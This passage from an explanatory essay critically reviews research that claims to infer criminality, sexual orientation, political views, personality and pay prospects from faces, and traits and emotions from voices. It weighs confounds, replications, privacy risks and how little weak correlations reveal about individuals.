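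Bowyer and colleagues think the label "criminal" makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken before he ever thinks of a crime, after he decides on one, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. For a program to detect criminality in any of them, he would need to have carried a visible mark from birth, as Lombroso supposed, or his face would need to have changed at one of these moments. Laws also vary, so the same act may be a crime in one state and legal in the next.

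This is a good argument against a visible mark of guilt, but it doesn't rule out a correlation between appearance and conviction. Men are convicted more often than women, and a photograph usually shows a person's sex. A program could use that to predict convictions a little better than chance without detecting criminality.

Wu and Zhang's network would be useless for picking out criminals, by their own calculation. They assumed that 0.36% of people are criminals, that the network catches 89% of them, and that it wrongly flags 7% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then 0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964), or 4.39%. They said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method, although in the original paper they had claimed to "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces.

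### The papers of 2020

Researchers repeated the mistake with larger collections. In 2020 Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported in the *Journal of Big Data* that their program was 97% accurate at telling 5,000 mug shots from 5,000 faces taken from five other collections. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the mug shots were paper prints digitised with a single model of camera, while the other pictures showed live people and came from various cameras. The two sets of pictures were also stored in different file formats. Hashemi and Hall had noticed that the sources differed but thought this might have helped the program only slightly. They later agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

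In the same year Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, announced a paper called *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*. In its press release, the university claimed 80% accuracy "with no racial bias" and said the software was meant to help the police prevent crime. After an outcry, it took the release down at the request of the faculty involved and said they were updating the paper to address concerns. The claim about bias was implausible because, as Bowyer and colleagues observe of policing software in general, a program trained on police data is likely to reproduce any racial bias in the data.

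They also proposed that journals reject any paper in which the pictures for each label come from a different source. For researchers who still want to try, they suggested comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. The test pictures should stay secret so that nobody can keep adjusting the program until it scores well on them.

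Some research on how people judge faces had the same flaw. A Cornell team found that people could tell criminals from non-criminals, but it had compared mug shots with photographs of students on campus. A later Cornell study used pictures from a single source, and people's accuracy was low, though still above chance.

### Dating photographs and the hormone theory

The Stanford study had better labels, because people had stated their own orientation. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski collected more than 35,000 pictures of white Americans from a dating site, ran them through an existing face-recognition network and fitted a regression to its output. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) summarises the results as pairwise accuracies. Given one picture each of a gay and a straight person of the same sex, the program picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five pictures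 of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. People who looked at the same kind of photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

Wang and Kosinski explained the result with the *prenatal hormone theory*, which holds that boys exposed to less of the male hormones called androgens in the womb, and girls exposed to more, are more likely to grow up gay. Androgens also affect the growth of the face, so gay men should have somewhat more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones. The average faces in the study fitted this prediction. Gay men appeared to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men. Classification from the outline of the face alone scored 75% for men and 63% for women, and they argued that an outline is hard to change by grooming. They wrote in their preprint that the results gave "strong support" to the theory, but in the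 published version, in 2018, they said only that the results were consistent with it.

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, offered a different explanation. Todorov is the psychologist whose face models appeared in the previous section, and the other two worked on machine learning at Google. They noticed that in the Stanford pictures the average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average gay man seemed to wear glasses, so they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their habits and appearance. Gay and lesbian respondents wore glasses more often and liked how they looked in them. Straight men were 35% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why the average straight man in the pictures had darker skin.

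They then tried to guess orientation from the answers. Given two women, one lesbian and one straight, one rule was to guess that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and to toss a coin if both or neither wore it. This rule was right 63% of the time. With six more questions, about things like hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, a simple classifier reached 70%, almost as good as the Stanford program with one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, even though very tall women were more common among the lesbians.

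The differences in face shape could come from the camera angle. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. The average straight man's face differed from the average gay man's in these same ways, and his nostrils were more visible, as a low camera would make them. Angle and anatomy are hard to separate in a flat picture. Kosinski and Wang reply in *Author Note* that their network was built to recognise people, and therefore to concentrate on features that don't change. But a researcher in New Zealand had tested the same network and could tell from its output, with 92% accuracy, whether a face was smiling and, with 100% accuracy, whether the head was turned to the right.

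The survey shows that presentation alone is enough to match the program's result for women. It doesn't show that the program used presentation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also gave no comparable figure for men, for whom the program did better.

### What the replications found

Two later studies used new photographs to test these explanations more directly. Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, collected 20,910 pictures from dating sites without restricting them by race or country, and trained three programs.

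| What the program used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a face-recognition network | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial landmarks and outline | 62% | 72% |
| A heavily blurred picture | 63% | 72% |

The basic result held up, though accuracy for men was much lower than in the Stanford study. But predictions from images blurred to little more than the main colours of the face and its immediate background were as accurate as predictions from the shape of the face. This counts against anatomy as the main source of the accuracy. Leuner also found no correlation between head pose and orientation, which weakens the camera-angle explanation. The programs still worked when he controlled for glasses and facial hair. Their predictions for each person also stayed the same across portraits in which the Stanford study's critics had posed as gay and straight stereotypes, though he tested only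 a handful of people this way.

In *Where Do We Come From?*, a 2022 Northwestern University dissertation, Dawei Wang (not the Wang of the Stanford study) tested how much presentation reveals sexual orientation in photographs of more than 15,000 white dating-site users. Software scored each picture on 12 attributes, such as smiling, head angle and glasses. These scores alone predicted orientation with a pairwise accuracy of 61% for women and 55% for men, so the attributes explain part of the effect, though not much of it for men.

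In the published version of his study, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), he went further and masked the pictures until only a thin border of background was left. A program could still classify orientation better than chance. It could also do so from just three numbers per picture, the brightness of the red, green and blue channels. Gay men had posted brighter pictures than straight men. The shape of a man's face doesn't affect the colour of the wall behind him, so at least some of the information comes from the photograph and not from the face.

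The original Stanford data are also disputed. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on a reanalysis from an anonymous psychologist, whose collaborators had shuffled the order of the posted data, repeated the selection of pictures and got pairwise accuracies below 57%. Gelman had not run the code himself, and Wang and Kosinski had warned that they had removed some variables and added noise to protect the people in the pictures. The alleged problem remains unproven, and Leuner's figures don't depend on it because they come from different photographs.

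### A warning about privacy

Kosinski and Wang say they published to warn people. They argue that companies and governments already used face recognition, and that gay people deserved to know what it could reveal. Some countries punish homosexuality with death. They illustrate the danger with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a program that can pick the gay man out of a pair of one gay and one straight man 91% of the time. Of the 100 men the program ranks highest, 47 are gay. Of the top ten, nine are. A government could use such a list to find some gay men if it didn't care about the straight men it also caught.

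Kosinski and Wang add that the threat would remain even if all the differences came from grooming and lifestyle, since people make many of these choices without thinking. This is a good reply to the grooming critique, and the later work supports it. If brightness and background reveal people's sexual orientation, blurring or masking their faces won't protect them. But this reply requires only that photographs differ with orientation, whereas the hormone theory requires that facial anatomy does. Kosinski and Wang now say the study was never about the origins of sexual orientation, yet they still cite the theory as evidence that their classifier detected something real. They also report that the lesbians in the pictures wore less eye make-up and more baseball caps. Less feminine grooming would also make an average face look less feminine, so the pattern can't show whether hormones or grooming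 explain it.

The evidence behind the warning also doesn't show how well the software works on people who hide being gay, who have most to fear from it. The people in the dating photographs had stated their orientation publicly, and many had presumably chosen pictures to attract partners. Someone who hides being gay may avoid the signals that the program relies on. Wang and Kosinski found similar accuracy with Facebook pictures, but according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the gay men in those were also open about their orientation.

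### Accuracy without a theory

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, see both cases as examples of a more general mistake, which they call the *theory-free ideal*, the belief that an algorithm can find the truth in data without prior assumptions. Galton and Pearson held a similar view and collected measurements in the hope that facts would be enough. Andrews, Smart and Birhane argue that assumptions come in anyway, because people choose the pictures and labels and decide what a correlation means. Nobody examines these assumptions because the method is supposed to have none, so a high score makes physiognomy look like a scientific finding.

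Andrews and colleagues accept that a program can't succeed on new faces unless it has found a real pattern. But they say the pattern could have many causes, some in the world and some in the way the researchers gathered the data, and a program's accuracy doesn't show which of these is responsible. In their view, only biological evidence about the mechanism could support a biological explanation.

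I would expect this argument to persuade most statisticians, but the paper overstates parts of it.

They write that it is impossible to control for overfitting (memorising the training examples) with fewer than 2,000 images, but testing on held-back pictures checks for this. They say that head tilt and camera angle were the strongest signal in the Stanford pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed this but did not measure it, and Leuner's result contradicts it. They also argue that a program trained on labels only predicts the labeller's judgement. This is true of "criminal" but much less so of "gay", because people give that label to themselves.

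Removing every confound would mean discarding the 89.5% and 97% figures for criminality, because in both studies the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. Better-controlled studies of human judges suggest that a small correlation between facial appearance and convictions might remain, but it could come from the way police and courts treat people with certain faces.

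For sexual orientation the answer is less clear, since neither the Stanford study nor the two replications photographed gay and straight people under identical conditions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which human judges did no better than chance once pose, lighting, glasses and make-up were controlled, though software might do better. Leuner's 62% and 72% from facial landmarks are the closest available figures for face shape, but expression can move landmarks too. Kosinski later used standardised photographs in a study of political views and found a weak correlation.

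Even a correlation that survived all these controls would not confirm the hormone theory, because genes or a lifetime of different facial habits could also link faces to orientation. Andrews and colleagues cite a twin study in which 52% of gay men's identical twin brothers were also gay, compared with 22% of fraternal twin brothers, which suggests that hormones in the womb can't be the only cause. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to measure hormone exposure before birth and see whether it predicts both face shape and orientation.

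## Software that predicts personality and political views from photographs

After the Stanford study of sexual orientation, Michal Kosinski tested whether software could also predict people's political views from their faces. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain, about a tenth of them from Facebook and the rest from a dating site. As in the Stanford study, a classifier used the output of an existing face-recognition network, this time to predict whether each person was liberal or conservative. Given one liberal and one conservative from the American dating-site users, the program identified the conservative 72% of the time. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tests.

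Some of this accuracy comes from demographic cues. White people, older people and men are more likely to be conservative in the United States, and a face usually shows age, sex and race. But accuracy fell only to 69% when Kosinski compared people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. A program trained on American dating pictures also worked on Facebook pictures (71%) and on British dating pictures (67%), so its accuracy didn't depend only on the quirks of one website.

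The 72% applies only to people who called themselves liberal or conservative. On the dating site, 17% of users called themselves centrists, 26% didn't know, and another 8% or so chose "green", "libertarian" or "other". Kosinski excluded these users, about half the total. Excluding them makes the task easier, just as it's easier to tell tall people from short people if nobody of average height is included. Even among the rest, a pairwise accuracy of 72% means that a cut-off halfway between the two groups would label about 66% of people correctly.

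Kosinski also measured some features that people can change. Head orientation alone gave a pairwise accuracy of 58% among the Facebook users, and facial expression gave 57%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and looked surprised more often. Together, the measured features, including glasses and facial hair, reached only 59%, compared with 73% for the full program. Kosinski accepts that such features, if measured better, might account for the whole result. In notes quoted in VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*, he called physiognomy unscientific but said some of its claims "may have been correct, perhaps by a mere accident".

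Such measurements can miss the influence of clothing, as a Danish study found. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a network on about 3,300 pictures of candidates in local elections, cropped around the face and converted to greyscale. Heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, revealed that the network was using the men's shirt collars. After a tighter crop, the share of men it classified correctly fell from 65% to 61%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers point out that the usual way of cropping faces, which earlier studies had also used, leaves some of the surroundings in the picture. The candidates the network judged right-wing also tended to look happier.

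### Photographs taken in a laboratory

In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* (2023), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang removed most of these cues by taking the pictures themselves. They photographed participants at a private American university, whose average age was 22. Everyone wore the same kind of black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and pulled their hair back. Assistants had them clean their faces until a fresh wipe picked up no make-up. Each participant sat at a fixed distance from the camera, faced it squarely, breathed out slowly and relaxed their face.

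The analysis covered 591 people, who had answered five questions about their voting and their political views. Kosinski and colleagues subtracted the part of each person's score that could be predicted from age, gender and ethnicity. They then predicted the remainder from the person's face, using a regression fitted to the other 590 people. The predictions correlated with the remainder at 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), which means they accounted for about 5% of its variance.

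They compare this with the 72% of the earlier study, which they convert to a correlation of 0.38. They suggest the laboratory figure is lower because the sample was smaller and the participants couldn't choose how to present themselves. But the laboratory study also included people with moderate views. If everyone left out of the dating-site study had been in the middle of the political scale, a correlation of about 0.31 across all the users would have produced the 72%. So the drop caused by the controls may be smaller than it looks.

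The controls rule out clothes, beards, lighting and most of the effect of pose. Kosinski and colleagues also found that skin colour, eye colour and any remaining facial expression did not predict politics. They found only one measurable difference, slightly smaller lower faces among liberals (a correlation of 0.14). The width-to-height ratio, which earlier researchers had linked to aggression, again had no predictive value.

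A face wipe could also leave other differences in place, such as plucked eyebrows, and the eyebrows were among the areas that most affected the predictions. Diet, smoking, sunlight and dental work can all change a face and vary with social class. The researchers recorded ethnicity only as white or not white. They got 0.22 again when they used only the 436 white participants, but white Americans also differ in ancestry, which can be related to both facial shape and politics. The sample included 341 Democrats and only 49 Republicans, so the program was mostly separating very liberal students from less liberal ones.

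Stable facial features also may not be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues list much the same explanations as the kernel-of-truth debate, from self-fulfilling treatment to habits that mark the face, and their data can't distinguish between them. The results show that some of the signal remains when people can't dress or pose for the camera, which threatens privacy whatever the cause.

The program also worked, less well, on 3,401 official portraits of American, British and Canadian politicians. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 overall, 0.15 in the United States and Canada, and 0.08 in Britain. This is good evidence that the laboratory result wasn't a fluke of one group of students, because the program's training photographs included no smiling politicians and offered little information about smiles or ties. But politicians are an odd test group because, as Kosinski and colleagues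 note, conservative voters may simply prefer candidates with a certain kind of face.

Their claim about human judges is much weaker. They report that people did about as well as the program, with a correlation of 0.21, but this is the highest of fifteen correlations. They had 1,026 online raters judge five faces each and averaged different numbers of ratings per face. With one rating, the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reached 0.21 with eleven ratings, which only 145 faces had received, and was back at 0.02 with thirteen.

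Averaging can't explain a rise that large. If one rating correlates with the truth at r, the average of n equally good ratings whose errors are unrelated correlates at no more than about r√n. For eleven ratings and an r of 0.02, that limit is about 0.07. Most of the 0.21 therefore probably reflects luck in which faces got eleven ratings. Many raters also seem to have answered carelessly. Their answers to "tends to vote for liberal candidates" and "tends to vote for conservative candidates" should have been opposites, but were almost unrelated.

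### Personality from self-submitted photographs

Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to personality in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*. They advertised on social networks for Russian-speaking volunteers, who filled in a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves in return for a free personality report. The instructions asked for a neutral expression, good lighting and no make-up. About 25,000 people took part. After removing careless answers, celebrities' faces, obvious smiles and poor pictures, the team was left with 12,447 people and 31,367 photographs.

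One network reduced each face to 128 numbers, and a second learned to predict the five questionnaire scores from them, separately for men and women. The team tested the result on 1,245 people whose pictures it had held back from training. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.14, for openness in women, to 0.36, for conscientiousness in men, and averaged 0.24. Kachur and colleagues calculate that, with the average correlation, the software would correctly pick which of two random people scored higher on a trait 58% of the time.

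The ground truth here is better than in most studies of faces because it comes from people's reports about themselves rather than strangers' impressions. The photographs are the weak point. Kachur and colleagues say they can't separate the face from make-up, camera angle, slight expressions and other choices people make when photographing themselves. Conscientious people may also follow the photo instructions more carefully, which would produce a real correlation between pictures and conscientiousness, perhaps the strongest among the five traits, without any link to the shape of the face.

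The predicted traits were also related to one another differently from the traits measured by the questionnaire. Agreeableness went with slightly higher openness to experience on the questionnaire but with lower openness in the predictions. Several other relationships were too strong. Kachur and colleagues suggest picture quality as one possible reason, since a network that reacts to a sharp, well-lit photograph could raise or lower several scores at once. They list two companies among their affiliations and recommend the method for matching people with products, teachers or business partners where speed matters more than accuracy.

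### The Photo Big 5

Four American finance researchers then used an updated version of this software to study careers. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) call the software's output the "Photo Big 5" and report that it predicts business graduates' schools, pay and job changes. An earlier draft (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) had already set out the method and figures.

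The researchers began with LinkedIn profiles of people who had graduated from 110 leading American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. The profiles came from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. After dropping people without a usable photograph and those whose first job was abroad, the researchers had 70,593 men and 26,316 women. The updated software, which its developers had trained on about 128,000 people, scored each photograph on five traits.

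For men and women separately, they fitted an equation of the form

ln(pay) = b₁A + b₂C + b₃E + b₄N + b₅O + controls,

where the letters stand for the scores on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness, and the b's are weights chosen to fit the data. The first five terms added together give the part of someone's pay that the equation attributes to the photo scores. Guenzel and colleagues ranked everyone by this sum and compared the average of the top fifth with that of the bottom fifth. They call the top fifth's personalities "desirable", but the word only means that similar scores went with higher pay in this sample.

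The top fifth's predicted pay in the first job after the MBA was 8.4% higher for men and 11.8% higher for women, controlling only for graduation year. Adding controls for race, age, business school, a software rating of attractiveness, facial expression, glasses, blur and signs of photo editing cut the gaps to 4.3% and 4.7%. Comparing people within the same occupation reduced them further, to 2.8% for men and 4.2% for women. Extraversion had the largest positive weight for both sexes with all the controls included.

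Guenzel and colleagues stress that the 4.3% gap for men is larger than the 3.5% gap between Black and White graduates. They also call it much larger than the effect of attractiveness, which was 1.4% for men. But the 1.4% is for one standard deviation of attractiveness, while the 4.3% is the gap between the top and bottom fifths, which are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. Over that distance, attractiveness would be worth about 3.9% to men, nearly as much as all five photo scores together. For women, the gap for the photo scores is still much larger than the one for attractiveness.

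The gaps are also small compared with the differences in pay among the graduates. A quarter of the men earned less than about $89,000 in their first job and a quarter earned more than about $179,000. If pay and photo scores roughly follow bell curves, with pay on a logarithmic scale, a gap of 4.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03, or about 0.1% of the variance. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained, but they argue that employers also use school rank, which explains little of it too.

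### What the pay gap could be measuring

The salaries used for these graduates are estimates, not observed earnings. Revelio estimates pay from a person's job title, company, location, experience and seniority, using public sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Two consultants with the same title, office and experience therefore get much the same figure, even if one negotiated a much higher salary. The study can show that people with certain photo scores end up in certain kinds of job, but not that they earn more than colleagues in the same post or do the work better.

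Nobody measured the graduates' personalities, as Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* pointed out. The software's accuracy figures come from Russian-speaking volunteers who tried to look neutral, but the researchers applied it to American professionals who had chosen a flattering picture for employers. The software did give similar scores to LinkedIn and business-school directory photos of the same 273 people, taken eight years apart on average. This shows that it responds to something lasting, but that could be a physical feature such as nose length rather than personality.

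The men's scores give a stronger reason for doubt. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at +0.41 among the men who filled in Kachur and colleagues' questionnaire, but the photo scores for those traits correlated at −0.30 among the men on LinkedIn. The correlation between conscientiousness and openness was −0.12 on the questionnaire and +0.64 in the LinkedIn photo scores. It would be surprising if these traits were related in opposite ways in American MBA graduates and Russian volunteers, though the two groups may differ. The women's photo scores are closer to the questionnaire's pattern.

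Guenzel and colleagues' best evidence that the scores measure personality is that their correlations with outcomes such as schooling and pay are a little like those of questionnaire scores in older research. For example, conscientiousness goes with better schools and extraversion with better-paid jobs. But the results depend on which other variables are controlled for. For women, extraversion goes with lower pay in the simplest version of the equation and with higher pay in the fullest. For men, the weight on conscientiousness is no longer statistically significant when the equation includes the business school.

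A LinkedIn portrait also reflects money and effort. Some people hire a photographer, have their teeth straightened and know how a banker is expected to look. The controls for blur and photo editing account for only part of this. Many of the portraits may also have been taken after the men got the jobs that the pictures supposedly predict, since the men finished their degrees at about 30 on average but looked about 34 in their photographs.

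Even a perfect measure of the face could predict pay just because employers see faces too. If they prefer applicants who look outgoing, a program that detects an outgoing look will predict who gets the better job, whether or not those applicants are outgoing. Controlling for attractiveness removes only part of this preference. The 2026 paper also reports that people earn more when their photo traits match the demands of their occupation, but that could happen if employers hire people who look suited to the job. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports the researchers' own warning that facial features are plausibly correlated with how other people see someone, so using them in hiring could reinforce existing biases.

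Personality could explain the whole correlation of about 0.03 between photo scores and pay, but so could a slight preference for certain looks. If the scores correlate with a trait at 0.24, and the trait correlates with pay at about 0.12, personality alone would produce a correlation of about 0.03 between the scores and pay. A better test would give the graduates a personality questionnaire and check whether the photo scores still predicted pay among people with the same answers. If they did, the software would be picking up something other than the personality that the questionnaire measures.

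### What a weak correlation is worth

Chandler (2026), in *Strategic CSR Privacy*, highlights one objection from a column in *The Economist* about facial analysis in hiring, that "aggregate patterns do not tell you how an individual will perform". A short calculation shows how little use these patterns are for predicting an individual's performance.

Suppose a photo score and a trait both follow bell curves and correlate at r. Measure both from their averages in standard deviations, and write the score as X and the trait as rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is everything about the trait that the photo misses. If each person is a point with coordinates X and Z, the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. People with above-average scores fill one half of the plane, and people with an above-average trait fill another half, turned by an angle whose cosine is r. The two halves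 overlap in an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing by π, the angle of a half-plane, gives the chance that someone who scores above the median is truly above it:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.22, the formula gives 57%. Of 500 people the program puts in the upper half, about 285 belong there, compared with 250 by chance. The formula also gives the share of random pairs that a score ranks correctly, so a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to Kachur and colleagues' 58%.

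| Prediction | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that a high scorer is truly above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views, one human rater, laboratory photograph | 0.02 | under 0.1% | 51% |
| Political views, software, laboratory photograph | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Personality, weakest result (openness, women) | 0.14 | 2% | 54% |
| Personality, strongest result (conscientiousness, men) | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
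| Men's estimated first pay from the Photo Big 5, all controls | about 0.03 | 0.1% | 51% |

Supporters of the technology reply that its predictions can be useful without being right about every individual. Kachur and colleagues argue that the value of a selection method grows with the number of decisions and the size of the pool, and photographs are cheap to process. Kosinski warns, for the same reason, that crude guesses about millions of voters could make political advertising more effective.

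The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants and takes the 1,000 with the highest photo scores, again with r = 0.22. Those chosen will average about 0.39 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, while applicants chosen by lottery would average about the mean. But about 350 of the 1,000 chosen will be below the median, and the employer will reject about 820 of the 1,000 applicants who are highest on the trait.

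The gain also shrinks when the employer cares about performance rather than the trait. If the trait correlates with performance at 0.2, and the photograph carries no other useful information, the score correlates with performance at only 0.044. The people chosen will perform less than a tenth of a standard deviation better than average. An employer who already has CVs and interviews may gain even less, because the photograph may repeat what those show.

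It also matters whom the mistakes harm. An advertiser who misjudges a voter wastes a fraction of a cent, but when an employer misjudges an applicant, the applicant loses a job. If many employers buy the same software, they will all reject the same applicants. Human interviewers make mistakes too, but their impressions of faces differ so much that an applicant whom one dislikes has a fair chance with the next.

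Guenzel and colleagues say their paper is not an argument for using photo scores in hiring. They call the practice *statistical discrimination*, which means judging a person by the average of the people they resemble. An employer could adjust the software to select equal shares of each race and sex, but it would still reject some white men because their faces resembled those of less agreeable white men. In their view, this fails to respect people as individuals. It also weakens the incentive to improve, because becoming more reliable doesn't change a person's face. Niessner (2025), a co-author, also lists inequality of opportunity as a concern in her slides.

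Guenzel and colleagues were less cautious in 2025. In the abstract of that year's draft, they called the Photo Big 5 "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", partly because a photograph is harder to fake than a questionnaire. The 2026 abstract drops that recommendation and mentions hiring only as an ethical concern. They also acknowledge that if employers adopted the technology widely, applicants might start editing their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery, which could erode the advantage over questionnaires.

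## What a voice reveals about its speaker

A voice recording, like a photograph, combines several influences. It reflects the speaker's body, their mood and manner at that moment, the language and accent they grew up with, and the microphone and the room. Someone who claims to hear character in a recording has to rule out these other explanations for what they hear.

### How a voice is measured

Air from the lungs makes the two vocal folds in the throat open and close. The number of cycles per second is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as *pitch*. The 181 men recorded for *Linking men's voice pitch to actual and perceived trustworthiness across domains* (Schild, Stern and Zettler, 2020) had an average pitch of 121 cycles per second, with a range of 87 to 174. The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. These resonances, called *formants*, depend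 on the length and shape of the vocal tract. Inhaling helium raises the formants without changing the pitch.

Researchers also measure loudness, speaking rate, pauses and how much the pitch varies. *Voice quality* depends on how the vocal folds vibrate. In a breathy voice, air leaks between them, and in a creaky voice, they open slowly and irregularly. Software estimates voice quality from small differences in length (*jitter*) and strength (*shimmer*) between one cycle of vibration and the next, and from the amount of noise mixed in with the regular vibration.

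The way a voice is recorded affects its measurements. Loudness depends on the distance to the microphone, so Stern, Schild and colleagues set all the recordings in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?* (2021) to the same level. This also removed anything loudness might have revealed about the speakers. When they filtered the background noise out of one set of poor recordings, the formant measurements became implausible.

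A neural network doesn't need a list of measurements. Developers typically train it first on many hours of unlabelled speech, hiding short stretches and having the network predict what belongs there from the surrounding sound. This teaches it to turn each short piece of sound into a long list of numbers. Developers then fit a classifier to those numbers, as in the studies of photographs, using labels such as "angry" or "extraverted". Traces of the room and the microphone in the recordings can become confounds, as lighting and camera angle can in photographs.

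### Impressions from a single "hello"

Listeners form an impression of a stranger from less than half a second of speech. For *How Do You Say 'Hello'?* (2014), McAleer, Todorov and Belin recorded 64 Scottish speakers reading a passage in a neutral tone and cut out the word "hello". They played the clips to 320 people, who each rated the voices on one of ten traits. The trustworthiness ratings, averaged across 28 raters, had a reliability of 0.93, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between two typical listeners. Two dimensions, again valence and dominance, accounted for about 88% of the variation in the ratings.

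It is much less clear what makes a voice sound trustworthy. Among the Scottish men, higher-pitched voices seemed more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.51. But Baus, McAleer and colleagues also played the recordings to Spanish listeners for *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages* (2019), and a reanalysis by Schild and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 for those listeners.

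How much listeners trust a voice also depends on what they would be trusting the speaker with. Schild and colleagues had 95 people judge the voices of their 181 men. When a man had a deep voice, listeners were more willing to trust him with money but thought he was more likely to cheat on a partner. Pitch was almost unrelated to ratings of general trustworthiness.

### Pitch and personality

These ratings don't show whether the listeners were right. Stern and colleagues made the largest direct comparison between voices and personality, a preregistered analysis of 2,217 speakers from eleven datasets. Dominance scores were available for 988 speakers and Big Five scores for 1,433, all from self-report questionnaires. After adjusting for sex, age and formants, they found that a pitch one standard deviation lower was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more dominance (95% interval 0.08 to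 0.45) and 0.23 more extraversion (0.08 to 0.38). Pitch had no clear link with agreeableness or conscientiousness, and formants had no convincing link with any trait.

Stern and colleagues call the results for dominance and extraversion substantial, but they measured pitch in standard deviations of men and women combined. Most of that spread comes from the difference between the sexes. Sex and pitch correlated at −0.93 in their data, so pitch varies only about 0.37 times as much among people of the same sex (√(1 − 0.93²)). A man whose voice is one standard deviation deeper than the male average would therefore score about 0.27 × 0.37 = 0.10 standard deviations higher on dominance.

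The correlations with voice pitch are even smaller when only sex is held constant, at −0.04 for dominance and −0.06 for extraversion. Even if the correlation with dominance were −0.10, only about 53 in 100 people with deeper voices than most of their sex would be above the median for dominance.

In a later study, *Does pitch make for an extraverted voice?*, Ostermann, Stern and Penke (2025) analysed recordings of group discussions instead of people counting or reading aloud. They found that any link between average pitch and extraversion was probably too small for a listener to notice, but that more extraverted people tended to speak more loudly and vary their pitch more. This is plausible, since talking in a lively way is part of what people mean by extraversion. But it also means that the result depends on the occasion, because an extravert reading out a safety notice may sound like anyone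 else.

Smaller studies have produced different lists of traits. *What Does Your Voice Reveal About You?*, with 138 speakers, found that the voice was informative mainly about openness, emotionality and conscientiousness. In a sample of that size, about one in twenty correlations between unrelated measures will fall outside ±0.17 by chance, and a study of voices can easily test dozens of correlations.

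### Honesty and fidelity

Most of the evidence shows no link between a man's voice and his moral character. Schild and colleagues gave their 181 men a questionnaire on honesty and humility, then had them play a trust game for real money. Pitch correlated at 0.07 with the questionnaire and −0.04 with the share of money the men returned. Listeners' judgements of whom they would trust with money correlated at −0.03 with the share returned. None of the other acoustic measures predicted honesty either.

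The questionnaire did predict how much the men returned, with a correlation of 0.23, so the game measured something real that the listeners failed to hear. The sample was too small to rule out a correlation of about 0.1 between voice and honesty, but a link that weak would be useless for judging an individual.

Sexual infidelity is the possible exception. Among men who had been in a relationship, those with a pitch one standard deviation higher had half the odds of reporting that they had ever cheated. Women's guesses from the recordings were slightly accurate, while men's were not reliably so. Only 25 men admitted cheating, though, and the link with pitch was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included other features of the voice. *Your Cheatin' Voice Will Tell on You* also reports that listeners could assess speakers' history of infidelity, but it goes well beyond the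 evidence in suggesting that the voice may have value as a "cheater detection tool". Schild and colleagues point out that deep-voiced men may have more opportunities to cheat, and in their study pitch was unrelated to honesty about money.

### Emotion in acted and natural speech

Software for recognising emotion from speech is designed to detect a temporary state, and what it learns depends on who labelled the recordings. Many collections use actors. CREMA-D, for example, contains 7,442 clips of 91 actors performing the same 12 sentences in six emotions. The labels in such collections describe the emotion performed, which the actor may not feel.

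Natural recordings raise a different problem, because nobody knows what the speaker felt. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains that MSP-Podcast, a collection of more than 151,000 podcast clips, takes its labels from a majority vote among listeners. The ground truth is therefore consensus about how a speaker sounds. In a 2025 competition based on these recordings, at least five people labelled each clip, and the organisers left clips without an agreed emotion out of the test, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). Excluding these clips, like excluding centrists from Kosinski's study, makes the task easier than real use, where much speech is ambiguous. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) keeps more of the disagreement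 by training on the share of listeners who chose each emotion.

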